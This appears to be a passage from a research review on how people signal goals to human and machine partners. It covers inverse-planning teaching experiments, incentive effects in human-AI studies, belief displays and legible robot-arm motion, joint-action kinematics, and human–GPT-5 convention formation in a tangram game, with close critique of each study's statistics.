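The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group went out of their way to step on several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when safe white ones were available, and walked back and forth where two safe colours met. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the Do group. They still earned about as many points as the Do group, because stepping on safe tiles didn't lose them any. As the model predicts, people will retrace their steps to help a learner when the extra steps don't lower their score.

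The detours also helped a standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Ho and colleagues found that it recovered the true values of the tiles better from the Show group's paths than from the Do group's, even though it did not account for people trying to teach.

### When each step costs a point

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2021) returned to the subject in *Communication in Action*, using human observers and a task in which people had to give something up to signal.

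Its first experiment appears to analyse the 2016 tile data again, since the task is the same and 58 people remain after the same exclusions. The experiment adds observers, who watched the recorded paths and judged which colours were safe. Ho and colleagues write that paths from the Show group increased accuracy "by 1.5 times". That figure comes from a logistic regression, so it refers to the odds of a correct answer, and the gain in accuracy is smaller. For example, an observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 82% of the time. Telling observers that the person had been trying to communicate multiplied the odds by a further 1.14.

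The experiment in which signalling could lose players points had 80 new participants, 39 in the Do group and 41 in the Show group. In each round, players earned 50 points for reaching a goal tile, but lost one point for each step and ten for each red tile they landed on. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes threw the player two squares instead of one, which could carry them safely over a red tile. The jumpers worked three times in four in some rounds (strong) and one time in four in others (weak), and all participants knew which kind they had. The Show group also knew that a partner would watch and then say whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Players in this group won 50 points if the partner was right and lost 50 if the partner was wrong.

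The Show group made more jumps per round, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on red (p < 0.0001 for both). Extra jumps would help even an observer who only counts how often the tiles work. Risky jumps also suggest that the person expects the jumper to work, because someone who dislikes losing points would otherwise be unlikely to try to clear a red tile. An observer would understand this only by thinking about what the person intended, so the larger share of risky jumps suggests that people expected the observer to do so.

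They were mostly right to expect to be understood. In a final experiment, 320 people watched these rounds and judged the jumpers. The Show group's paths multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.31, which would raise an observer's accuracy from 75% to 87%. Telling observers that the person was trying to show them something made no detectable difference this time (p = 0.90).

To describe people who weigh the task against the message, Ho and colleagues replaced the third formula of 2016. In the new model, the value of a step is

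points earned + β × (rise in the observer's probability for the truth) + value of the best continuation.

The last term is discounted slightly for being in the future. The number β sets how much the person cares about being understood. If it is zero, they are only doing the task. In the jumper task, the average fitted value was 5.68 in the Show group and 1.49 in the Do group. The model with β fitted the Do group's behaviour significantly better than plain planning did, even though nobody had asked them to signal anything. Some of what the model counts as communication is therefore probably something else, such as a liking for jumps.

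People in the experiment signaled even when it lost them points, but the penalties were small. A right answer from the partner was worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so an extra step made up for its one-point penalty if it raised the partner's chance of being right by one percentage point. Jumping over a red tile with a strong jumper had a one-in-four chance of losing ten points, an expected loss of 2.5 points, which a gain of 2.5 percentage points would offset. People who understood the rules therefore had good reason to signal generously.

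### Watching afterwards and helping live

A worker in the tool-fetching task faces a much harder trade-off. Each detour delays the worker's arrival and can save at most the time the fetcher would otherwise spend waiting, which is usually a few steps. Ho and colleagues' results show that people can plan a path around an observer's beliefs and will give up a little to do so, but not that they would take two extra steps to save a helper three steps.

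The tasks also differ in when a signal is useful. A signal is no use to the fetcher once it has picked up a tool, but Ho and colleagues' observers saw each path after it was finished, so a signal in the last step was as useful as one in the first. The measure in the experiment with three goals reflects this. It records the side from which a person entered, which usually goes with an earlier choice of route but doesn't show at which step an onlooker could have named the goal.

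Whether repeating a move helps to show a goal also depends on the observer. A human who sees someone step towards a station, back away and step towards it again may well take the repetition as emphasis. Under the tool-fetching rule, a step and its reversal cancel, as they do after a slip, so a worker who looped like the Show group would lose two steps on each loop without giving the fetcher any information.

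Showing has limits even among people. In the teaching game in *Show or Tell?* (2020), demonstrations were more robust than language when teacher and learner perceived the scene differently, but they were less likely to convey nuance. A path should be able to show which station a worker is heading for, because that goal is simple, but it may not show that the worker wants the small wrench first and the large one in a minute.

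### What each bonus paid for

The experiments told so far differ in whether they asked people to make themselves clear and in what they paid them for.

| Task and group | What people knew or had to do | What the bonus rewarded | Change from the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-fetching, Incentive | Knew that the fetcher had to infer the goal | Few steps | No detectable change in clarity |
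| Tool-fetching, Instruction | Had to make the goal clear early | Few steps | 11 or 12 points more clear runs |
| Three goals, Show | Had to show the goal to a partner | The partner's success | 26 points more telling entries |
| Coloured tiles, Show | Had to show the safe colours to a partner | Own points and the partner's | More variety and more loops |
| Jumper tiles, Show | Knew that a partner would judge the jumpers | Own points, plus or minus 50 for the partner's answer | More jumps and riskier ones |

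One reading of the table is that bonuses change only the behaviour they reward. People took few steps when that earned them a bonus, and tried to help their partner succeed when the bonus depended on the partner's success. If so, designers of human-AI teams should pay people for the team's result and not expect a bonus for individual speed to help the team.

The table can't establish that the bonus made people clearer, because Ho and colleagues changed the pay and the instructions together, and either could have produced the effect. The Instruction group is evidence against that explanation, since they became clearer while their bonus still rewarded taking few steps. That result is fragile, as the previous section explained, but it is the only one of the five in which the request and the bonus favored different behavior.

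Recent work on incentives in human-AI studies offers a broader but less direct test, because participants decide when to take an AI's advice rather than how to move so that an AI can work out their goal.

The clearest support comes from Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*. They start from the effort that thinking takes. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward r, a wrong one costs a penalty p, and working the answer out alone costs effort worth c. A rational person then accepts the AI's answer whenever

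P(AI is right) ≥ P(I am right) − c / (r + p).

A person who earns six pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one and values the effort saved by deferring at a penny will defer to an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are. A bonus for correct answers alone does not remove this incentive, so Holstein and colleagues proposed paying extra for correct answers that people reach on their own.

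In one experiment, 180 people sorted distorted photographs into categories, with 60 in each of three groups. One group earned six pence for every correct answer. A second earned three pence, plus another three if they had chosen to solve the item themselves. The third also earned three pence, plus a six-pence bonus for solving the item themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The first group accepted the AI's answer without trying on 51% of items, the second on 13% and the third on 20%. The third group did so on 10% of items where the bonus was available and 45% of items where it wasn't.

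The last comparison does not establish that people change only what they are paid to change, because the items also differed. The bonus was available where the AI was unsure, and people rely less on an unsure AI anyway. Even without the bonus, the first group accepted the AI's answer on 22% of the items where humans do better than the AI and 73% of those where the AI does better. The third group accepted it on only 52% of the items where the AI does better. Most of these items probably carried no bonus, so people also seem to have changed some behaviour they were not paid to change.

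Holstein and colleagues also report that accuracy rose only where the bonus was available. The gain was 1.3 percentage points there and 1.0 points elsewhere. Only the first is statistically significant, but the two are practically the same size. The significance is also doubtful. The overall accuracy gain is 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people per group would normally give a t of about 0.5. The published t is 5.04, so the weights in the analysis seem to have made the sample look much larger than it was. The effect on reliance is large enough to remain significant after any reasonable correction.

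In the second group, many people chose to solve an item and then gave the same answer as the AI (45%, against 17% in the first group). Some of them will have agreed with it, but others wrote that they had done it for the bonus. Holstein and colleagues wanted to pay for independent thought, but people could earn the bonus just by clicking "solve". A bonus for clear paths would carry the same risk. If it depends on the fetcher's rule for what counts as clear, people will learn to satisfy the rule, whether or not that makes the team faster.

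Other studies contradict the strict reading more directly. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about minor visual details in films and offered them advice from an AI that was almost always wrong. Some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. These participants asked for advice less often than those with no money at stake, on an average of 4.9 of the six questions compared with 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 compared with 5.3 in the next. They weren't paid to ask less often, but did so because they thought asking affected their chances.

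Paying people for results can also make them use AI more. In *The Effects of Compensation Structures on Large Language Model Adoption* (2026), a laboratory experiment, participants were more likely to use a language model under performance pay or tournament pay than when they received a lump sum. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a price-estimation study with almost 1,500 participants, the same two kinds of pay led people to spend longer on the task and rely more on an algorithm's advice. None of these schemes rewarded using or avoiding AI as such, so a better reading is that a bonus changes whatever behavior people believe will earn it.

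That belief can be wrong. In Marcoccia and colleagues' first experiment with both money at stake and AI advice, participants answered 17% of the questions correctly and said "I don't know" to only 2%. They lost about six cents per question on average, but would have lost nothing by always saying "I don't know". Their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, so they must have expected to earn more by answering. In two later experiments, which reminded participants of the stakes before every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% and from 1% to 7%, still far below the share among people without AI.

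A bonus may also fail to improve the performance it rewards. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) offered a bonus to people checking facts in AI-written sentences. The bonus equalled their hourly pay, and they earned it if they got at least 80% right. Without AI assistance, average accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the AI either. The threshold was far above the average, and the instructions already urged everyone to put quality before quantity, so many people may already have been doing nearly their best.

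The wider literature is inconclusive. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of human-AI decision-making with paid online participants, published up to 2023. Bonuses appear in 52 of them, but only 12 discuss what effect the incentives might have had, and the effects they describe are mixed. Only five discuss how the researchers explained the payment to participants. The ambiguously worded tool-fetching bonus is a typical case.

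For a worker with an AI helper, this evidence suggests that paying for the team's time would encourage clear paths only if the worker sees how an unclear path slows the helper down. A direct test would separately vary the request to be clear and the bonus, which Ho and colleagues changed together. Half the workers would get the request, and within each half, some would earn a bonus based on their own steps and others based on the team's time. If pay for team time works without the request, workers can find clear paths themselves once they have a reason to, but if it works only with the request, they also need to be told that their path communicates their goal to the helper.

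## Letting people see what the helper believes

A helper can show people how it is interpreting their path while they walk, instead of explaining beforehand that the path carries information. In the small grid with station A at (3,3) and station B at (3,0), a worker bound for A might set off to the right. If a display shows that the fetcher still considers B possible, the worker can rule B out by turning upwards at step 2, two steps sooner than if they had kept going right until they had to turn.

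### The 2025 experiment

Amitai and colleagues tested such a display in a version of the tool-fetching task with four numbered stations. They recruited 313 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed data from 279 after excluding outliers and people who gave incomplete data or failed attention checks. Everyone had to reach the goal station efficiently and in a way that the fetcher could easily interpret. Participants played four scenarios of rising difficulty, three times each, so that they could try different paths.

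One group did not see the fetcher's beliefs, meaning the probabilities it assigned to the stations. A second group always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible. The third group could see the same information by clicking a button.

None of the main measures differed significantly between the groups. The last column, calculated from the F values, shows how much of the variation between people the display accounts for.

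| Measure | F | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until the fetcher joined the worker | 0.036 | 0.965 | 0.03% |
| Time taken | 0.075 | 0.928 | 0.05% |
| Satisfaction | 2.24 | 0.11 | 1.6% |
| Workload | 1.455 | 0.235 | 1.0% |

If the groups were about equal in size, their average scores for steps differed by at most 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.3. An improvement of half a standard deviation from the display would very probably have shown up, but an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation could have gone unnoticed.

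Amitai and colleagues don't say how many of the 34 people left out came from each group, or how they defined an outlier. Some of those people may have needed an unusual number of steps because they badly misjudged the fetcher, and a display might have helped them most.

In the group with the button, people who clicked more often were neither faster nor more satisfied. The information may still have helped, because people who were struggling may have clicked more, which would hide any benefit.

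### Did people feel better about the teamwork?

According to the paper's title, sharing beliefs "Boosts Collaboration Perception, Not Performance". The rating scales don't establish the first half of that claim, but they don't rule it out either. The gap in satisfaction between the highest and lowest groups was about 0.3 standard deviations. If people without a display had differed from everyone else by that full amount, comparing the two directly would have given p = 0.035. But Amitai and colleagues report neither this comparison nor the groups' averages, so it isn't clear who was more satisfied.

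They base their claim on people's written answers to open-ended questions. ChatGPT sorted the answers into themes, and the first author checked the result.

| Group | How they chose their path | How they described the fetcher | Looking back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view | 40% tried to signal early | 40% saw randomness or inefficiency | 36% were confused |
| Constant view | 45% tried to save the fetcher steps | 50% said it waited until it was confident | 49% had tried to influence it |
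| View on request | 50% used trial and error | 25% described closer interaction | 40% understood its logic in unclear situations, 45% found it inefficient or unresponsive |

The percentages can't be compared across groups because each group has its own themes. Forty percent of the people without a display wrote about signalling early, but the paper doesn't give the figure for the other two groups. The themes also overlap, since signalling early saves the fetcher steps. The prompt told ChatGPT to look for differences between the conditions, which makes it likely to find some. A second coder who didn't know which group an answer came from would have been a useful check, but the paper mentions none.

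The answers make it plausible that a display helps people understand why the fetcher is standing still, but understanding a partner doesn't necessarily mean enjoying the collaboration. Amitai and colleagues write that people with access to the fetcher's beliefs felt more in control and more satisfied, though the results on their own satisfaction scale don't confirm this.

Other experiments offer somewhat better evidence that people's view of a partner can improve without the team performing better. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, had 60 people play the cooking game Overcooked with an artificial partner. The half who could see what the partner intended to do next trusted it more (p = 0.028) and rated its contribution higher (p = 0.019), but their teams scored no better (p = 0.370). Trust and contribution were two of four scales, and neither result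 would survive a strict correction for testing four. The display also showed the partner's own plans, not its beliefs about the person. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) is closer in that respect, because its agent, built on a language model, inferred what its human partner was thinking. This ability made people feel better understood without significantly changing the team's performance.

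### Why the scores did not move

People may already have been doing nearly as well as they could. The task asked everyone to be easy to interpret, and in the 2021 experiment only such a request detectably made paths clearer. Amitai and colleagues also scored people on how many steps the team took, offered performance incentives and let them play each scenario three times. Even people without the display could see when the fetcher waited and when it set off, which revealed much of what the display would have shown.

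A poor path may also have wasted very little time. In the small grid, a worker who picks a shortest route to A at random keeps the fetcher waiting for only 0.75 steps on average, even if the toolbox is just one step away, so a display could save no more than that. The scenarios in the 2025 experiment had more stations, so their figures will differ, but a display can save little wherever only a few paths are worth taking and the differences between them are small.

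Amitai and colleagues favour cognitive load as an explanation, the idea that extra information can overwhelm people and cancel out its benefit. People with a display reported no significantly greater workload and took no longer, which is evidence against a general overload. The researchers suggest that interpreting the display may instead have caused brief spikes in load at critical moments. A questionnaire at the end of the game would miss those spikes, but the time between key presses might reveal them.

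The published results can't separate the first two explanations, but comparing each team's steps with the best and worst sensible paths in each scenario could. If people were close to the best path and far from the worst, they had found the clear routes without help. If the two paths were close to each other, the choice of path hardly mattered. The first of the three attempts would be especially useful, because people had not yet had a chance to learn from the fetcher's reactions. The experiment would also need groups that weren't asked to be clear, to test whether that request had made the display redundant.

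### A robot arm that shows its guess by moving

A more encouraging result comes from shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot infers the goal and adds movements of its own. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem with straight reaching movements. When two objects are close together, the person can't tell from such a movement whether the robot has inferred the right goal, so they keep steering.

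Their robot makes its guess visible through its motion. At each moment it identifies the goal g* that it considers most likely and chooses the movement a that maximizes

λ · [log P(a | g*) − log P(a | g′)] − distance left to g*.

P(a | g) is the probability that a noisy-rational person with goal g would make movement a, and g′ is the other goal that best explains that movement. Here λ is the weight on clarity, not the rationality parameter. At λ = 0 the robot simply heads for the goal. At higher values it swings towards the side that distinguishes g* from g′. The person's share of the combined command starts at 60% and can fall to 20% as the robot grows more confident and gets closer. If the person lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

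Twenty people first tried this on a screen, with λ set to 0, 5 or 10. The two goals were only about two degrees apart as seen from the starting point, so a direct path gave almost no sign of which one the person wanted. Halfway through each run, the program paused for participants to say whether the robot had understood their intention and which goal it had inferred.

| Weight on clarity | "Yes, it understood" | Named the inferred goal correctly | Collaboration rating (out of 10) |
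|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 6.95 |

Guessing between two goals gives 50%, so people watching the direct path did barely better than chance. Answers to the first question are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues don't report how often the robot had inferred the right goal, and "no" was the correct answer when it hadn't. The higher weight didn't improve collaboration further, and some people found the robot too assertive.

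Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, with λ set to 0 or 1. When the arm moved legibly, they rated it 8.25 out of 10 for intuitiveness, compared with 5.08 otherwise, and their control effort was 27% lower (p = 0.004). Runs also took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The test statistic for duration is zero, so no participant was faster with the legible arm.

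Liu and colleagues conclude that people recognized a correct guess and handed over control earlier, but they didn't measure when people let go. In the simulation, control effort was the average strength of the joystick input over a run, which falls if people let go sooner or push more gently throughout. If the researchers calculated effort the same way for the arm, longer runs also lower the average. Multiplying effort by duration suggests that total steering fell by roughly 18%. The arm also moved differently, so people may have steered less partly because its new path needed less correction.

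Liu and colleagues also did not test a robot that is confident but wrong, which might be the case where a clear signal matters most. They warn that legible motion could make the robot's wrong guess more noticeable and harder for the person to ignore.

### Displays that leave the robot unchanged

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether letting people see a robot's belief about their goal changes what they do. In the experiment, 25 people steered a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. In one condition they had no assistance. In the other five, the arm inferred their goals and blended its commands with theirs by the same rules, so that only the feedback differed. The arm gave no feedback in one of these five conditions, and in the other four it showed or spoke either its best guess or its confidence in several possible goals.

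With any kind of feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's true goal more of the time and changed less often. The inference rule was fixed, so this improvement must have come from people steering in a way that the robot could interpret better. This is the most direct evidence here that feedback about a helper's beliefs can change behaviour. Giving the confidence figures was not detectably better than giving only the best guess. Belsare and colleagues don't report whether people finished any sooner.

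Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, found that people steered a robot less when they could see the probabilities it assigned to the possible goals. In their online study, 25 people watched a robot begin to move and chose whether to guide it or let it continue. They let it continue more often when they could see the probabilities. In a second study, ten people steered a real robot arm and gave fewer inputs with the display. The researchers analyzed 30 pairs of runs from these ten people as if they were independent, so the p-value for that result is too low. Hoegerman and colleagues also say that people intervene more when the robot is wrong, but they report tests only for the reduction in steering.

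Showing people the robot's planned path may be more useful than showing them only the goal it has inferred. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) had 27 people, divided into three groups, steer a robot arm while wearing augmented-reality headsets. The group that saw no visualization left the joystick alone for 33% of the movement, compared with 39% for the group that saw a sphere around the inferred goal and 58% for the group that also saw the robot's planned path. Only the 58% figure differed significantly from the 33% (p = 0.010).

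That doesn't prove that showing the goal alone is useless. With nine people per group, the sphere's effect of six percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points. Brooks and Szafir also don't test the two visualizations against each other, and a comparison based on their published averages would give p of about 0.07. The idea that people may need to see more than the goal is still relevant to tool-fetching, where the display showed which stations were possible but not what the fetcher would do next. A worker could see that station B was still possible without realizing that the fetcher was about to lose a step.

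The timing of the information may matter too. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, had ten people guide a robot arm while playing a distracting game. Showing the inferred goals in a headset instead of on a screen did not reduce the time they spent guiding the arm. Adding a wristband that vibrated when the likely goals called for different movements did reduce it. Every condition included some feedback, so the experiment didn't test whether feedback is better than none. The fetcher could use a rule like the wristband's and alert the worker only when it reaches the toolbox and still can't choose a tool.

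### Why the two tasks came out differently

The tool-fetching result and the robot-arm result conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted it as a success when people steered less, even though runs took longer on average. Amitai and colleagues scored only the number of steps until the players met. The legible arm would have scored worse on a measure like that.

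People also had different uses for what they learned. Someone who sees that a robot arm has correctly inferred their goal can let go of the joystick and save effort at once, but a worker who sees that the fetcher has done so still has to walk to the station. The information helps the worker only when the fetcher is undecided or wrong and a better step is available in time.

The groups without extra information also differed in how much they could tell from the helper's behaviour. Liu and colleagues placed their goals so that ordinary motion would be ambiguous, and people failed to read it. The fetcher's behaviour was easier to follow, and 65% of participants across all three groups noted that it responded to the worker's direction.

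Another difference is that Liu and colleagues used motion, while Amitai and colleagues used a display, which people have to look at while they are busy with something else. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Belsare and colleagues got their improvement with displays on a separate tablet. The experiments' design may have contributed more. In the robot-arm studies by Liu and by Belsare, each person tried the robot with and without the extra information, which makes small effects easier to detect and invites people to rate one version against the other. In the tool-fetching experiment, each person saw only one version.

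If a display changes what people do, the helper also has to interpret their actions differently. Hoegerman and colleagues built this into their model of the person. Without a display, the model applies a fixed penalty to the person's effort. With one, it multiplies that penalty by the probability that the robot assigns to the person's goal. If the robot gives the true goal a probability of 0.1, the penalty for pushing the joystick is only a tenth as large, so the person will push hard to correct the robot. At 0.9, they will tend to let go, and the robot can take that as confirmation.

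Twelve people gave fewer inputs with the revised robot than with the standard version on three kitchen tasks (p < 0.001 for each). The new method also gives the robot more control while the joystick is idle, so the better model may not explain the whole reduction. A fetcher with a display would need a similar change, because a worker who sees that only the right station is left has no reason to keep signalling. A careless step after that is weaker evidence of a different goal.

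## Whether people treat a machine partner as they treat a human one

In all the tool-fetching and robot-arm experiments, the partner that had to work out the person's goal was a machine. Workers often passed up the clearest path, but we can attribute this to the partner being a machine only if they would have signalled their goal to a human. Psychologists who study joint action, in which people coordinate their movements to reach a shared goal, have measured what people do for human partners.

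### How people signal to each other by moving

Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013), in *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, used a task in which, as in tool-fetching, only one of the two partners knew the target. Seven pairs sat face to face, and each person had a bottle-shaped object with a narrow top and a wide base. The partners had to grasp their objects at the same moment. In each trial, one partner heard a tone that meant "top" or "base". The other heard only "same" or "opposite" and had to watch the partner's hand to find out where to reach. Nobody asked the informed partner to be clear, but their pay depended on how often the pair succeeded.

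People who knew the target raised their wrist higher when reaching for the top, and kept it lower when reaching for the base, than when they had to follow. They also reached their peak speed earlier, which left their partner more time to read the rest of the movement. This is legible motion in Dragan and Srinivasa's sense, and they produced it without being asked. It is less certain how much they exaggerated, because Sacheli and colleagues compared them with followers, not with people acting alone. A follower who doesn't yet know where to reach may aim between the two targets, which would make the leader's movement look exaggerated by comparison.

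In a tapping experiment with a better control, Vesper and Richardson (2014, *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*) had pairs tap targets in time with each other when only one partner knew where the targets were. The informed partner lifted the hand higher and adjusted the height to the distance of the target, but only if the other person could see the whole movement, so the exaggeration was presumably for the viewer. Independent observers also found it easier to predict the target from the exaggerated taps.

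People may signal through their movements even when their partner already knows the goal. In *The role of shared visual information for joint action coordination*, Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2016) asked 16 pairs to move their mouse cursors to a target between two adjacent screens and to arrive together. Both partners knew the target, so they only had their arrival time left to signal. When they could see each other's movements, they took more curved paths than when a partition separated them. The area between the path and a straight line rose from 115 to 125 cm² (p < 0.01), and the movement took 56 milliseconds longer. The average gap between their arrivals was 109 milliseconds with a view of each other and 119 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When pairs could see each other, however, those with more curved paths arrived closer together once the other measures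 were held constant, so the signal may have helped the pairs who used it most.

Vesper and colleagues also report that people who couldn't see each other steadied their timing to make themselves predictable. Their arrival times varied by 108 milliseconds, compared with 152 when they first did the task alone. But when they did it alone again at the end, their times varied by 110, so practice could explain the whole improvement. The researchers reply that the steadier pairs arrived closer together, but two arrival times that each vary less will usually be closer to each other, whatever made them steady. The researchers' stronger argument is that in an earlier experiment of theirs, steadiness and synchrony went together only when people were trying to synchronize.

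### Choosing the path that costs the pair least

A person can also help a partner by taking on some of the partner's work. In *Rationality in Joint Action*, Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2019) call an action "coefficient" if it takes the least total effort for the pair, even if one of them has to do more. In their experiment, two people stood on opposite sides of a flat touch screen. One dragged a ball through either of two gaps in a wall, and the other took it from there to the goal. Barriers changed the length of each leg, so the shorter total route sometimes went through the gap nearer to the first player and sometimes through the farther one.

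The 12 pairs chose the shorter total route in 85% of trials where this meant using the near gap, and in 97% of trials where it required the first player to take a detour. The test statistic has its highest possible value in both cases, which means that each of the 24 people chose the shorter total route more than half the time.

When both routes were equally long, the first player took the longer leg 79% of the time, while people who did both legs alone began with the longer one only about a third of the time. This suggests that the first player wasn't simply planning the whole route as if for one person. The main pattern also held in a further experiment in which the same person always chose the gap, so people weren't just being generous in the hope that their partner would return the favour.

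How people weigh their own costs against a partner's seems to depend on whether the costs are alike. In *Computing Joint Action Costs*, Török, Stanciu and colleagues (2021) found that people gave the two similar weight and minimized the sum. In *Co-efficiency*, her doctoral thesis, Török (2021) reports that when partners had to perform different types of action, people still took the partner's costs into account but gave more weight to their own. Tool-fetching is closer to the second case, because a detour makes the worker take extra steps, while an unclear path makes the fetcher wait.

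What people can see may explain why they are this considerate with a ball but pass up clear paths that would take no extra effort. Both legs of the ball's route were on the screen before anyone moved, and the length of a line showed how much effort the partner would need. A worker has to realize that the fetcher is guessing, and then work out which first step would rule out the other stations. In the 2021 experiment, nobody had told the Baseline group that there was anything to guess. *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action* suggests by its title that people rely on rules of thumb to find the best plan for the pair. If so, a rule that works for visible distances may not cover a partner's uncertainty.

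### Movements aimed at a robot

The most direct comparison of a human and a machine partner is *A kinematic study on social intention during a human-robot interaction*, in which 11 people picked up a cube and dropped it into a humanoid robot's hands, a human's hands or a rectangular box. Their movements changed in similar ways for the robot and the human, but differed between the robot and the box. The adjustment was also associated with how much agency people attributed to the robot. With only 11 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the robot and the human, so it is weak evidence that people treat the two alike. People may also have moved differently for the box because it is a different physical target from a pair of hands.

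Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues' *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (2014) reports a much larger experiment on how people adjust to a robot's reactions. They asked 59 people with little or no experience of robots to teach eight everyday actions to a full-size humanoid, and analysed data from 58. The manner of the movement mattered for four of the actions, such as wiping a window with a sponge, while only the end state mattered for the rest, such as hanging up a telephone. After each demonstration, the robot either copied the whole movement or moved the object straight to its final position. People could then show the action again as often as they liked.

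People gave an average of 2.64 demonstrations when the robot reproduced only the end state and 1.56 when it copied the movement. The average rose to 2.99 when the manner of the action mattered and the robot ignored it. Repeating a demonstration is sensible when a learner has missed the point, although this robot was not learning and always responded to a given action in the same way. People also tended to repeat themselves when only the end state mattered and the robot had got it right. The published averages imply about 2.3 demonstrations in that case, compared with 1.6 when the robot copied the whole path. The paper describes this difference as not significant in one passage and as significant in another. If the difference is real, people took close copying as a sign of understanding even when only the end state mattered.

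The robot's gaze changed people's demonstrations while they were in progress. Vollmer and colleagues gave each participant a robot with one of three gaze patterns and compared the first demonstrations of each action, before the robot had tried to copy it.

| Robot's gaze | Length of demonstration | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the object or looked ahead to where it would go | 8.98 s | 0.24 m/s |
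| Shifted at random between the object's path, the person's face and the person's hand | 8.89 s | 0.28 m/s |
| Stayed fixed | 6.74 s | 0.32 m/s |

People took about a third longer with a robot that followed the action than with one that stared at a fixed point. They were about as slow with a robot that looked around at random, with no significant difference in speed between those two groups. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that random gaze opens a channel of communication even though it conveys no understanding. A simpler explanation is that people slowed down for a robot that seemed attentive, whether or not it was following. The random gaze was also fairly convincing, because the researchers had modelled its timing on infants watching their parents, and it was on the object or the start and end positions nearly nine tenths of the time.

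None of these participants taught a human, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have put more effort into teaching one. It does show that people change their movements for a machine when it visibly reacts to them. The fetcher in the tool-fetching task has no eyes, and a worker can tell what it has inferred only from whether and where it moves.

### Two good partners who fail together

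A more recent experiment, reported in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), compared human and machine partners directly, using words instead of movements. It used tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes that look vaguely like people. In each of 50 rounds, one player described a marked figure and the other had to pick it out from a grid of ten. Both then saw whether the choice was right, and they swapped roles for the next round. Every figure came up once in each of five blocks, so the players could form a convention by settling on a name for it.

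The partner was either another student or GPT-5, a language model made by OpenAI. Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants which, and gave the model the same instructions as the humans, plus some on how to format its answers. They also had GPT-5 play against a copy of itself. The human data come from 109 students. Another 59 signed up but didn't finish, in some cases because they or their partner lost the connection.

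| Pair | Correct choices, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block | Overlap with the pair's previous description of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, and at the end about twice that of two people |

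The overlap between two descriptions is the number of different words they share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. If a pair first writes "leaping dancer with raised arm" and later "leaping dancer", the overlap is two out of five, or 0.4.

Pairs of people soon settled on short nicknames. In 68% of their descriptions, they only compared the figure to something, such as an ice skater. Pairs of GPT-5 copies did this in only 5% of theirs, and the rest were long descriptions made up wholly or partly of shapes and positions. The GPT-5 pairs hardly shortened their messages, but they did form conventions. In the first block they did as poorly as pairs of one person and GPT-5, so they can't have started with a shared code, but by the second block they chose correctly 86% of the time. The mixed pairs didn't reach that accuracy in any of the five blocks.

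People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other. They may have been reacting to the partner's identity, since 83% of those who played with GPT-5 believed at the end that it was an AI. But GPT-5's own messages were long and many rounds had gone wrong, and either would make a person write more. Players were also asked about their partner after the game, so the failures may have led them to believe it was an AI.

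Jones and colleagues noticed another possible cause. In most combinations of players, a description resembled the previous one more closely if the previous one had worked. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, success made no detectable difference (p = 0.307). A person who picked the right figure from GPT-5's description therefore couldn't count on similar words next time.

In a second experiment, with 142 people, the researchers tried to remove these obstacles by instructing GPT-5 to use comparisons, write very briefly and shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Messages in the mixed pairs became as short as those between two people, and their balance of comparisons and geometry came close to the human one. GPT-5 also stayed closer to descriptions that had worked. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt (p = 0.04), but both accuracy (p < 0.001) and overlap in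 wording (p = 0.004) remained far below the levels for two people.

This result also makes it unlikely that people's beliefs about the partner explain most of the gap. The new prompt raised the share of people who thought GPT-5 was human from 12% to 59%, but pairs of a person and GPT-5 still did much worse than pairs of two people. Comparing the accuracy of people who thought GPT-5 was human with that of people who didn't would have been a further check.

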